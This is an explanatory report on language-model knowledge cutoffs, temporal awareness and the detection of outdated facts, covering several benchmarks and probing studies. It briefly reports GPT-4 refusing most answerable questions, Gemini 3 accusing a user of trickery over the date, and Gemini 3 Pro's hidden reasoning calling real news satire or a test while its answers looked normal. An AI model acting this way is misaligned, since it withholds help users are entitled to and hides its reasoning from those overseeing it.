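The stated cutoffs for the Gemini and Claude models match the measured dates exactly, but the measured date is the month when the decline in accuracy ended, and the decline can begin much earlier. Haiku 5.5 started to lose accuracy in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. On these questions, its stated cutoff of June 2026 marks the point where its knowledge had largely run out, and readers who assume the model is equally reliable up to that month will be misled. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell much more abruptly, from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, which is barely above guessing.

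GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite discrepancy, since its accuracy reached the low level four months after its stated cutoff. A second test, in which Li and colleagues asked it for the quarterly earnings of 50 large American companies, gave a similar result. It was right, within a small margin, on 87% of the results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after the decline ended. On the same test, Haiku 5.5's accuracy dropped hardly more than that of an older model used for comparison, so the date found with one kind of question doesn't always apply to another.

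A model can know things from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the date is only a guideline. It may cover only the pretraining data, and people who rate the model's answers later, during post-training, introduce some newer information. The paper gives a possible example from GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit that October. But if it did know, an ordinary test would have counted its first answer as ignorance.

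Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a few months after the stated cutoff before assuming that a model has no knowledge of events. The only firm limit is the release date, provided that the developer doesn't change the weights afterwards. Even then, a developer can add later facts through the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. The system prompt for Anthropic's assistant reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

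Even within finance, the date when a model's knowledge ends depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on whole-market movements, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic policy. The August date is later than the model's stated cutoff, perhaps because policy is easier to predict than prices. The researchers found no decline on the price movements of individual assets, which may only mean that the model never knew much about them.

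## Does a model know its own cutoff and today's date?

Most models give the wrong date for their own cutoff, which is why researchers need to measure it. Pęzik and colleagues asked models when their training data ended. Of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, 17 gave a date that was too early, a few of them by only a month. Six gave the right month, and none gave a date that was too late. Grok-4, from xAI, gave a date in late 2023, about a year before its stated cutoff of November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was nearly three years too early.

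A model's weights contain no record of when training ended, so when asked for its cutoff, it gives whatever date its training makes likely. Web pages that state a model's cutoff mostly appear after its release, so its training text contains few of them, but it contains plenty about older models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a stated cutoff of September 2021, and people have since posted many ChatGPT conversations online. This probably explains why GPT-OSS-120B gave that date. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021 as one of two answers, although its training data ran to June 2024. Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff may make the dates models give even earlier.

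Post-training can override all of this, since a developer can teach the model a date. That may be why all four of Meta's Llama models in the study gave exactly the cutoffs Meta states. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about what it claims to know. A change in post-training could also explain why Mistral Medium 3 named December 2023 as its cutoff and version 3.1 named November 2024. Their measured cutoffs were the same, since both versions' scores on news questions dropped in the same two months.

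### Asking about one fact at a time

A model that gets its cutoff wrong might still recognise which individual facts it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called FinDendro. Its focus was backtesting, which means checking a forecasting method on past events. A backtest of a language model is worthless if the model already knows what happened, and researchers often rely on the model's own output to tell whether it does.

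FinDendro contains 2,226 facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. They include 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and unemployment, 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 interest rate outcomes at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The researchers used the figures as first published, because later revisions would make a model's correct memory of the original figure look wrong.

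The researchers asked about each fact in four ways, all multiple choice and without web search. For inflation in June 2023, the first question asks only for the value and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The second asks the model to recall the value and lists each figure twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, giving eight options. The third asks the model to predict the value, again with options for already knowing the outcome and for not knowing it. The fourth repeats the third but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023.

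A model could score well on such questions without knowing much. Many of the figures barely change from month to month, and repeating the previous month's value would pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues left those out when measuring knowledge, which reduced the numerical facts to 1,007. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so for these facts they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change, and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. Random guessing gets a quarter of the numerical facts and a third of the rate decisions, so the chance level is

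(1,007 × 0.25 + 333 × 0.33) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

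GPT-5 knew about twice as much as it claimed. The percentages for claimed knowledge and accuracy cover slightly different sets of facts, because the researchers left some facts out of the accuracy score, but that doesn't explain the gap. Of the 1,109 scored facts from before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 denied knowing 46%, yet it picked the right value for three quarters of those. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance.

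GPT-5's denials may be more accurate than they look. The options for a share price are roughly one typical monthly change apart, so a model with only a rough idea of Intel's price in January 2021 could still pick $55.51 out of four. It could then truthfully say "I do not know this value" about the exact figure. The results by subject fit this reading. GPT-5 was right about 59% of the share prices but claimed to know 5%. For Federal Reserve decisions, where the only options are up, down and unchanged, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four larger models.

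The models' claims about what they know are somewhat informative. Among facts from the same period, each of the four larger models was more accurate on those it claimed to know, by between 8 percentage points (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 39 (GPT-4o). GPT-5's "I know" would be quite a good quality label, because the model was right 95% of the time when it said this, but its "I do not know" would be of very little use to a reader.

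Qian and colleagues also compared the date when each model's accuracy collapsed with the date when it stopped claiming knowledge. For GPT-5, both dates were in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later.

However, the same Llama model scored well on Pęzik and colleagues' questions about news up to February 2023, so it was not simply wrong about its cutoff. It knew a good deal about 2022, but not these particular figures. Its claims seem to have depended on how familiar it was with the period, regardless of the question.

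### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

The fourth question, with its pretended date, had a large effect on how often the models claimed to already know the outcome. The rate fell from 39% to 1% for GPT-5, from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama, but rose from 37% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the four, with GPT-5's going from 76% to 75%.

The denials are acceptable, since the question told the model to answer as it would have on that date. But the model's knowledge of the outcome shaped its answers. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 that the date was 31 December 2020, it labelled its answer a prediction and chose Intel's actual closing price for the end of January. Anyone running a backtest would have counted that as a successful forecast.

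Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that models don't reliably answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They told Llama-3.3-70B to ignore everything after a certain year and then asked whether some later event had ever occurred. The test covered 900 battles, wars and other events from the 13th century onwards, all of which the model could date correctly. The model gave the required "no" 72% of the time, and 90% of the time when it first had to restate the limit and recall a relevant fact with its date.

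### Two senses of the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a paper from Stanford University, suggests why a date in a prompt has such a limited effect. It found that models have two senses of the current year, which are learned at different stages and respond to different things.

The first shows up in verb tense. A model continuing "In 1960 there" will favour "was", and a model continuing "In 2045 there" will favour "will". For each year, the researchers added up the probabilities of the past forms (was, were) and of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The model's current year, in this sense, is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the present and future forms. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. The estimate from Cheng and colleagues'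 perplexity method was 2.71 years away, although they designed the method for a different question.

The second sense is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers measured it with ten prompts, such as one asking for a story about the current year that opens by stating the year.

Models pick up the tense year in pretraining, from ordinary sentences about dated events. The training data for Olmo 2 is public, so the researchers could count how often each year occurs with each tense. These models are pretrained in two stages. Depending on the counting method, the text implied a current year of 2017 or 2020 in the first stage and 2023 or 2024 in the second. The models' own tense year moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024.

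The year a model states becomes consistent only during post-training. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo 2 model gave answers that averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years. Afterwards it always answered 2023, the most common year in its post-training examples. When the researchers repeated the post-training with 200 added to every year in the examples, the model said the year was 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

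The researchers put the sentence "The current year is …" in the system prompt and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of the smaller Olmo 2 whose post-training had included a sentence of this kind. The model stated the given year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The year implied by its tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030.

The stated year is easy to change because it is a single answer, which the model learned late and can copy from its prompt. The tense year comes from many links between each year and the verbs that usually follow it, which the model learned from an enormous number of sentences in pretraining. In the larger Olmo 2 model, the researchers found a pattern of activity on the year itself that controls the tense. Stating the current year elsewhere in the prompt may not change the link between a year and its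 verbs. By editing the weights, the researchers could change either the stated year or the tense year, but not both at once.

The 1.7% comes from one small model, and other models vary a lot. Qwen3.5-27B stated the given year every time and adjusted its tenses to match in 53.3% of cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also stated the year every time but adjusted its tenses in only 1.1% of cases. The rate doesn't consistently rise with model size, since the still smaller Qwen3.5-2B adjusted its tenses in 36.2% of cases.

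### What a date in the system prompt fixes

Developers routinely give models the date. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the company's website and mobile apps use a system prompt to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. That prompt doesn't apply when developers use the model in their own software. Users on Google's developer forum, in *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, concluded that Gemini doesn't get the date automatically either. Google advises developers to give Gemini 3 Flash both the current year and its cutoff of January 2025, according to the guidance reproduced in Tabbit's *Google Official Structured Prompting Agent Workflow*.

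A model can do more with both dates than with either alone. Suppose the prompt for the assistant in the Lisbon example gives today's date as December 2026 and its knowledge cutoff as June 2025. The assistant can work out that its information about the transport minister is eighteen months old and warn the user. It can also calculate people's ages correctly and put the right year in a web search. With only today's date, it would have to rely on its own estimate of its cutoff, which may be off by years. A long conversation can also contain two correct cutoffs. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model that earlier messages with a different cutoff may be accurate, because users can switch models midway.

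But the weights still make Valadouro's name the more likely answer, and the model has to infer that eighteen months is long enough for an answer about a minister to go out of date, but not one about a capital city.

For a few important events, developers add the fact itself to the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Donald Trump's inauguration. Without this addition, Claude Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, attributes this to the model's cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. According to Daily News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Details Post-Cutoff Export Control Suspension*, the prompt for the later Opus 5 describes an export control suspension from 12 to 30 June 2026. This method only works for events that the developer thinks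 of in advance, which are unlikely to include less prominent ones such as a change of transport minister in Portugal.

### New papers that look like fakes

Publishers and conferences have begun to screen manuscripts for references that a language model made up, and some of the screening tools are language models themselves. A model doing this screening needs to allow for its own cutoff, because a title it doesn't recognize may be made up or may belong to a paper that came out too late to be in its training data.

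*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave models the bibliographic details of real and fabricated papers, mostly in machine learning, and asked whether each was valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The table shows how often models wrongly called a real paper hallucinated when they couldn't look anything up.

| Model | Real papers from 2021–2023 | Real papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
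| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, wrongly flagged as fabricated 56.2% of the real papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025, which it could not have seen. GPT-5.4, with data to August 2025, wrongly flagged 28.0% of the 2024 papers and 56.8% of the 2025 papers. A later cutoff helps, but many of the remaining errors concern papers that were already out when the training data ended.

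The two Claude models showed no such increase. They have the latest cutoffs of the models in the table and may have seen the papers in training. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the titles of real papers and asked for the authors. It had accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, which suggests that it tended to accept unfamiliar papers, although a model may recognise a title without being able to name the authors. The percentages also shift over time. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the older papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same name and with the same prompt.

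Kim and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt that the model's training data had a cutoff, without giving the date. They also instructed the model to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer than the cutoff or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

GPT-5.1, which had previously always given a verdict, answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of the newer entries and 52.7% of the older ones. It no longer flagged any real papers from 2024 or 2025, but it was now judging only about 25 of the 448 newer entries. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of the newer entries and 8.7% of the older ones. When it did give a verdict on a real newer paper, it was wrong 9.7% of the time, down from 18.6%. Of the other two models that Kim and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B almost stopped giving verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little.

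GPT-5.1 may have been cautious about older papers because the reminder also told it to abstain on any paper it couldn't recall, rather than because it misjudged its cutoff. But leaving the cutoff date out of the reminder probably made the task harder. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, puts its cutoff in 2021, which would justify uncertainty about every paper in the test. Giving models their actual cutoff date would show more clearly whether they can apply it.

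### Models that disbelieve the news

Some models have rejected the correct date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, while it had no internet access. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ran only through 2024, denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it could go online, it apologised and, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

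Having an internet connection and the date didn't fully solve the problem. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026, when the model had both. Asked who led the American Department of War, it found news reports from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term, and its reasoning described them as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In another case, its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and it treated the date as further evidence that somebody was testing it with an invented scenario. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who didn't open the reasoning would not have noticed anything wrong.

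The mistake makes some sense given how models learn. In text written before 2025, everything set in 2026 is a forecast, a plan or fiction, because nobody could yet report on it. A model trained on that text has only seen detailed accounts of 2026 that were not true. The reasoning resembles a result from the Stanford experiments, where telling a model the date changed its answer about the year but left older associations in place.

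*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, January 2026) describes an error similar to that of Google's model. When Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, the model made a false claim about recent history and then stood by it.

There is less evidence about current models. The tests by Qian, Kim and their colleagues include no model released in the second half of 2026. Among the models from earlier that year, GPT-5.4 still labelled most real papers from 2025 as fabricated, while Opus 4.7 rarely did. Anthropic removed the sentence about Trump from its prompt for Opus 4.7, which Willison connects with the model's later reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026. A model that accepts the 2025 inauguration because it was trained on reports of it may still reject an equally surprising event that happens after its training ends.

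## Can a model tell which of its facts may have changed?

A model's weights contain no record of what happened after its training text ends. If the text ends in June 2025, it is the same whether a minister resigned that autumn or stayed for ten more years, so the weights, and anything a detector could find in them, are the same too. But the text does show how often ministers change, and it sometimes includes advance notice of a particular change, such as an election date or a coach's planned retirement. A model can therefore at most estimate the probability that a fact has changed by now.

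### How quickly facts go out of date

The simplest forecast assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in any month. Suppose football coaches stay for two years on average. About one in 24 then leaves each month, and the chance that a given coach is still there after 18 months is (23/24)¹⁸, or about 0.46. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps gives a slightly higher figure and a simple formula:

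P(still true) = exp(−t/T)

Here t is the time since the cutoff (ideally the effective cutoff for that subject), and T is the average time that a fact of that kind lasts. Multiplying the result by the confidence at the cutoff gives the chance that the claim is right today, as in the Lisbon example. The table uses a confidence of 0.95.

| Fact | T | Still true after 18 months | Right after 18 months | Right after 36 months |
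|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football coach | 2 years | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Head of government | 4 years | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The 50% chance of change assumed for the Lisbon minister corresponds to a T of about 2.2 years.

T varies widely between kinds of fact, and software can estimate it from dated records. In a medical example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), T was 4 days for a patient's blood pressure, 98 days for a treatment and 3,847 days (more than ten years) for a genetic mutation.

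The formula ignores how long a fact has already been true, so it poorly suits fixed terms of office. Suppose a model is asked who the American president is 18 months after its knowledge ends. The formula gives 0.69 whether that knowledge ends in June 2025 or June 2028. But a president who is five months into a four-year term in June 2025 will almost certainly still be in office 18 months later, while a president in a second term in June 2028 can't legally be.

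The rate at which a fact changes can also depend on circumstances, in which case no single T describes it. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, give the example of the country leading the Olympic medal table, which can change within hours during the Games but does not change between them.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

Early work on this idea predicted separately how long each fact would stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model on facts with known durations from Wikidata, a public database that records start and end dates. For each new fact, the model assigned a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. Zhang and Choi then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the probability that the fact would stay true for at least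 the time since training. If the system is 90% confident and the fact has a 40% chance of lasting that long, the adjusted confidence is 36%.

They tested this adjustment on two systems trained on answers from 2018, using 322 real search queries with answers as of 2021. By then, 157 of the answers had changed. The adjustment roughly halved the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for one system and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the other.

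Most of that gain came from lowering confidence overall. When Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by the same amount for every answer, the errors fell to 0.180 and 0.259, which is nearly two thirds of the improvement for one system and almost nine tenths for the other. A label that reflects how many facts have changed can be reasonably calibrated even if it is poor at identifying which ones.

The paper also shows GPT-4 being merely cautious, declining to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

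Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their method ignores when a fact began. If ministers typically serve four years and the current minister had served three and a half when training ended, the method still compares the full four years with the time since training ended. Typical durations also change, as with the record for the world's tallest building, which is broken more often as technology advances.

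Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, later tried simply asking large models whether the answer to a question would change. They used questions that people had put to a chat assistant, and linguists marked each one as changeable or permanent. The best of twelve models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875 on a scale where guessing gets 0.637 and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. A much smaller classifier trained for the task scored 0.906, though it mistook some changeable facts for permanent ones, such as how many works Stephen King has written. Some mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid. The answer becomes permanent once an author dies, so labeling the question correctly requires knowing whether the author is alive.

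The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker guide to whether those answers would change, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. Pletenev and colleagues also recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web. Its choice correlated at 0.66 or more with whether the answer could change, and at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. GPT-4o was apparently already using something like an answer's tendency to change to decide what to look up.

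A decay calculation requires an estimate of how long a fact will stay true, not just whether it can change. Piryani and colleagues asked models to sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer changes, from within an hour to never. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of questions and the right or a neighbouring class for 79%. Another language model had supplied the reference labels, and human annotators agreed with only 76% of a sample, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

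Picking a neighbouring class still changes the formula's result. A fact has a 22% chance of staying true for 18 months if T is one year, and a 61% chance if T is three years.

The models also adapted badly when the circumstances described in a question changed. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma the same question with two descriptions of the situation, which called for different classes. It was right about 47% of the time for one description and 45% for the other, but right on both only 15% of the time. Independent answers would both have been right about 21% of the time, so Gemma seems to have often chosen the same class both times. All the models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

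### Looking inside the model

A model may contain information about change that its answers don't reveal. As it processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict something from these numbers. A linear probe just computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

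The h values are the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means yes.

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, used linear probes to check whether six models with about seven billion weights distinguish changeable facts from permanent ones. They trained the probes on some kinds of fact and tested them on others. The probes' accuracy was usually at least 85% when the permanent facts had a single answer, such as a place of birth, and 74% to 88% when they had several, such as a country's neighbours. A classifier given only the wording of the question templates had accuracies of 64% and 60%, respectively.

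The models were also less confident about changeable facts, but post-training can shrink this difference. The base version of Llama 2 gave its first token an average probability of 0.55 on permanent facts with one answer and 0.28 on changeable facts. The chat version's averages were 0.88 and 0.79.

These probes detect whether a fact can change, but a label needs to give the chance that it has changed since a particular model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect such changes with another linear probe, which they call a drift probe.

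They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts in Wikidata, asking who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They counted a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. They then sorted the models' answers into five main categories. The examples come from a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022, and the counts cover all six models.

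| Category | Fact changed since cutoff? | The model named | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) | 1,903 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) | 454 |
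| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) | 396 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) | 2,139 |

Another 12,473 answers, well over half of the total, were wrong about facts that had not changed. These small models knew few of the facts. Among the wrong answers about changed facts, 72% matched nobody on record, although gaps in Wikidata may account for some of those. The drift probe therefore looks for changed facts in general, and most of the wrong answers about them were apparently invented rather than outdated.

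The difference between stale recall and confabulation matters for a quality label, because an outdated name is a better starting point for a search than an invented one. Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish the two, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. For one of the models, however, the dataset contained only 18 stale-recall answers.

### Separate from confidence

The drift probe had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts it had not seen in training, compared with roughly 0.5 for the confidence measures. Confidence was a poor guide even for plainly outdated names, since 31% of the stale-recall answers had lower uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

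To check whether the drift probe was just a better measure of confidence, Elbadry and colleagues trained similar probes for correctness and uncertainty. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the drift probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the other two. That alone is weak evidence that the drift probe measures something different, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

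Two further results are more convincing. The drift scores barely correlated with the correctness scores (at most 0.12 in size) or the uncertainty scores (at most 0.20). When the researchers deleted ten directions related to correctness or uncertainty from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe, its AUROC changed by no more than 0.006. A label would therefore be more informative if it showed the chance of change separately from ordinary confidence.

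### What the probe responds to

No detector can find an event in weights that were fixed before the event happened, so an AUROC above 0.9 needs explaining. Suppose half of all posts had a 90% chance of getting a new holder and the other half had a 10% chance. Someone who knew which half each post was in would score an AUROC of 0.90. On facts with at least one change before the cutoff, the drift probe averaged 0.93 for heads of government and 0.92 for coaches. Scores that high would require their departures to be remarkably predictable.

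The year in the question may partly explain the probe's scores. When the test included all years, the probe scored 0.94 to 0.98, because most changed cases concerned years after the cutoff and the year alone was a strong hint. Elbadry and colleagues therefore kept only later years for the main result, which lowered the scores to the 0.80 to 0.93 given above.

The year in a question may still hint at whether the fact has changed. The labelling procedure in the paper's appendix counts a fact as changed if the person who held the post in that year took office after the model's cutoff, so facts about later years are more likely to count as changed. For a model with a cutoff of September 2022 and posts that last four years on average, the decay formula gives a 7% chance of a change by the start of 2023 and 56% by the start of 2026. Removing temporal words from the questions lowered the average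 score only from 0.92 to 0.88, but the paper doesn't specify whether those words included the year.

Using the year is legitimate if the aim is a good forecast, since the decay formula uses it too. But the probe would then rely less on the model's knowledge than the result suggests. To test for this, Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a volatility baseline, which applies the decay formula to each post's own history. For example, if a post changed hands twice in the ten years before the cutoff, T is five years. On facts with at least one earlier change, the baseline scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the rest, the baseline scored 0.50 because it had no history to rank them by, while the probe scored 0.78.

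The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labels showing which other facts changed after the cutoff. The baseline used no such labels, and it didn't account for the average for the kind of post or the time already served. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of the question. A classifier of this kind did best in the test by Pletenev and colleagues.

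This gap matters because probes often take such shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model knows an answer may detect only the question's topic. If a model is generally weak on history, the probe may indicate that the model doesn't know about Abraham Lincoln even when it does.

The drift probe learns more than that coaches change more often than owners. In a larger test with 18 kinds of fact, Elbadry and colleagues trained it on 17 kinds and tested it on the remaining one. It averaged 0.82, compared with 0.88 when training included every kind. They scored each kind separately, so differences between kinds couldn't raise the score.

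The score also reflects more than whether an answer gives an old name. Stale-recall and anachronism answers both name someone who had left before the cutoff, but in all six models the average score was positive when the fact had since changed and negative when it had not.

In another test, Elbadry and colleagues gave the same questions to two models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal is specific to each model. But they had trained each model's probe separately, with labels based on that model's cutoff. A probe that had learned only to add up the time since the cutoff would also give higher scores for the model with the earlier one. Facts that didn't change between the two cutoffs would make a useful control,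 but the paper gives no results for them.

The remaining advantage may come from clues about particular people, such as a long time in office or an election that a leader was likely to lose. Some models may also have seen a little text from after the cutoff used in the study. Wikidata's editors may also update well-known posts promptly and leave obscure ones unchanged, in which case the labels would partly reflect how famous a post is. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

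### How many stale facts it would find

A forecast can be useful even if its origins are unclear, as long as it directs people to the right answers to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated an assistant that can check only 20% of its answers, starting with the most suspicious. The table shows how many of the stale facts each method of choosing answers would find.

| Way of choosing what to check | Stale facts found |
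|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token of the answer | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers were stale, checking 200 picked with the drift probe would find 63 of the stale ones, compared with 49 if the 200 were picked with the baseline. The other 37 or 51 would reach the user unmarked. Running the probe requires access to the model's hidden states, but the baseline needs only a public record of past changes, so anyone could apply it to a closed model.

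The simulation probably used easier questions than the rest of the study, or counted answers differently. Its results for random checking imply that the models were right about 65% of the time before any checks, but in the full dataset they were right on at most 18% of questions. Token uncertainty also found more than twice as many stale facts as random checking, although a similar measure had been close to chance at detecting changed facts. The simulation replaced every checked answer with the right one, but a real web search won't always find it.

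A separate simulation excluded invented answers by counting only errors in which the model named a real past holder. At the same 20% limit, the drift probe found 66% of these errors on average across four models, and the best of nine methods based on confidence or correctness found 34%. The simulation didn't include the volatility baseline.

The models don't seem to use this information, since they still give the outdated name. Elbadry and colleagues altered the hidden states, but along a different direction from the one the probe uses, so it is unknown whether the probe's direction influences the answer.

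Training a model to handle expiry itself has failed in at least one small test. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) stored changing facts in extra weights added to a model with three billion weights, and gave the model the current time as a separate input. They asked each question twice, once for a time before the fact changed and once for a time after. The model did not get both answers right for any of the 62 pairs. When the prompt contained the full dated history instead, the model got both answers right for 59 pairs.

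### Larger models and other kinds of fact

The drift probe's results come from models with two to nine billion weights, and they don't clearly show how it would perform on larger ones. The only direct comparison of sizes is between two Gemma 2 models with the same cutoff. On the original four kinds of fact, the probe scored 0.83 on the smaller model and 0.80 on the larger. With 18 kinds, it scored 0.77 on the smaller and 0.95 on the larger.

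Large models may give better results. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in a public collection of training text. The probe scored 0.95 on the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 on the quarter with the fewest. A larger model retains more of its training text, so more of its facts might resemble the well-documented ones.

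Timing is a practical obstacle because training the probe requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and few exist when a model is new. With releases as close together as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, a developer has only a few months of changes to learn from before replacing the model. Knowing the exact cutoff matters less. When the researchers assumed they knew it only to within a year either way, the score on 18 kinds of fact fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

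Nearly all the evidence concerns facts with a named holder and a date of change. The 14 additional kinds of fact included honours, company structures and media affiliations, but Wikidata records these in the same way as offices and owners. A probe trained on the original four kinds averaged 0.79 on the new ones. Elbadry and colleagues have not yet tested legislation, medical guidelines or software interfaces, which people often ask assistants about and which can change in part. A revised guideline may alter only one dose, so marking the whole guideline as changed would cast doubt on a lot of advice that is still correct.

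## Can a model tell which subjects it has read little about?

The drift probe worked best on facts that training text mentions often, but most facts are not mentioned often. Names follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few appear constantly and the great majority hardly ever. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the pretraining text of the Olmo 2 models, and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Most villages, court cases and dock engineers are far less famous than Luxembourg. *LMEnt* classes 99.7% of the people, places and other named things in Wikipedia as rarely or moderately often mentioned.

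### How accuracy rises with repetition

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions changes with the number of relevant documents in its training text. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from about 25% with ten relevant documents to over 55% with 10,000. When they trained a smaller model after removing documents from its training set, it did worse on the affected questions, so the repetition itself was improving accuracy.

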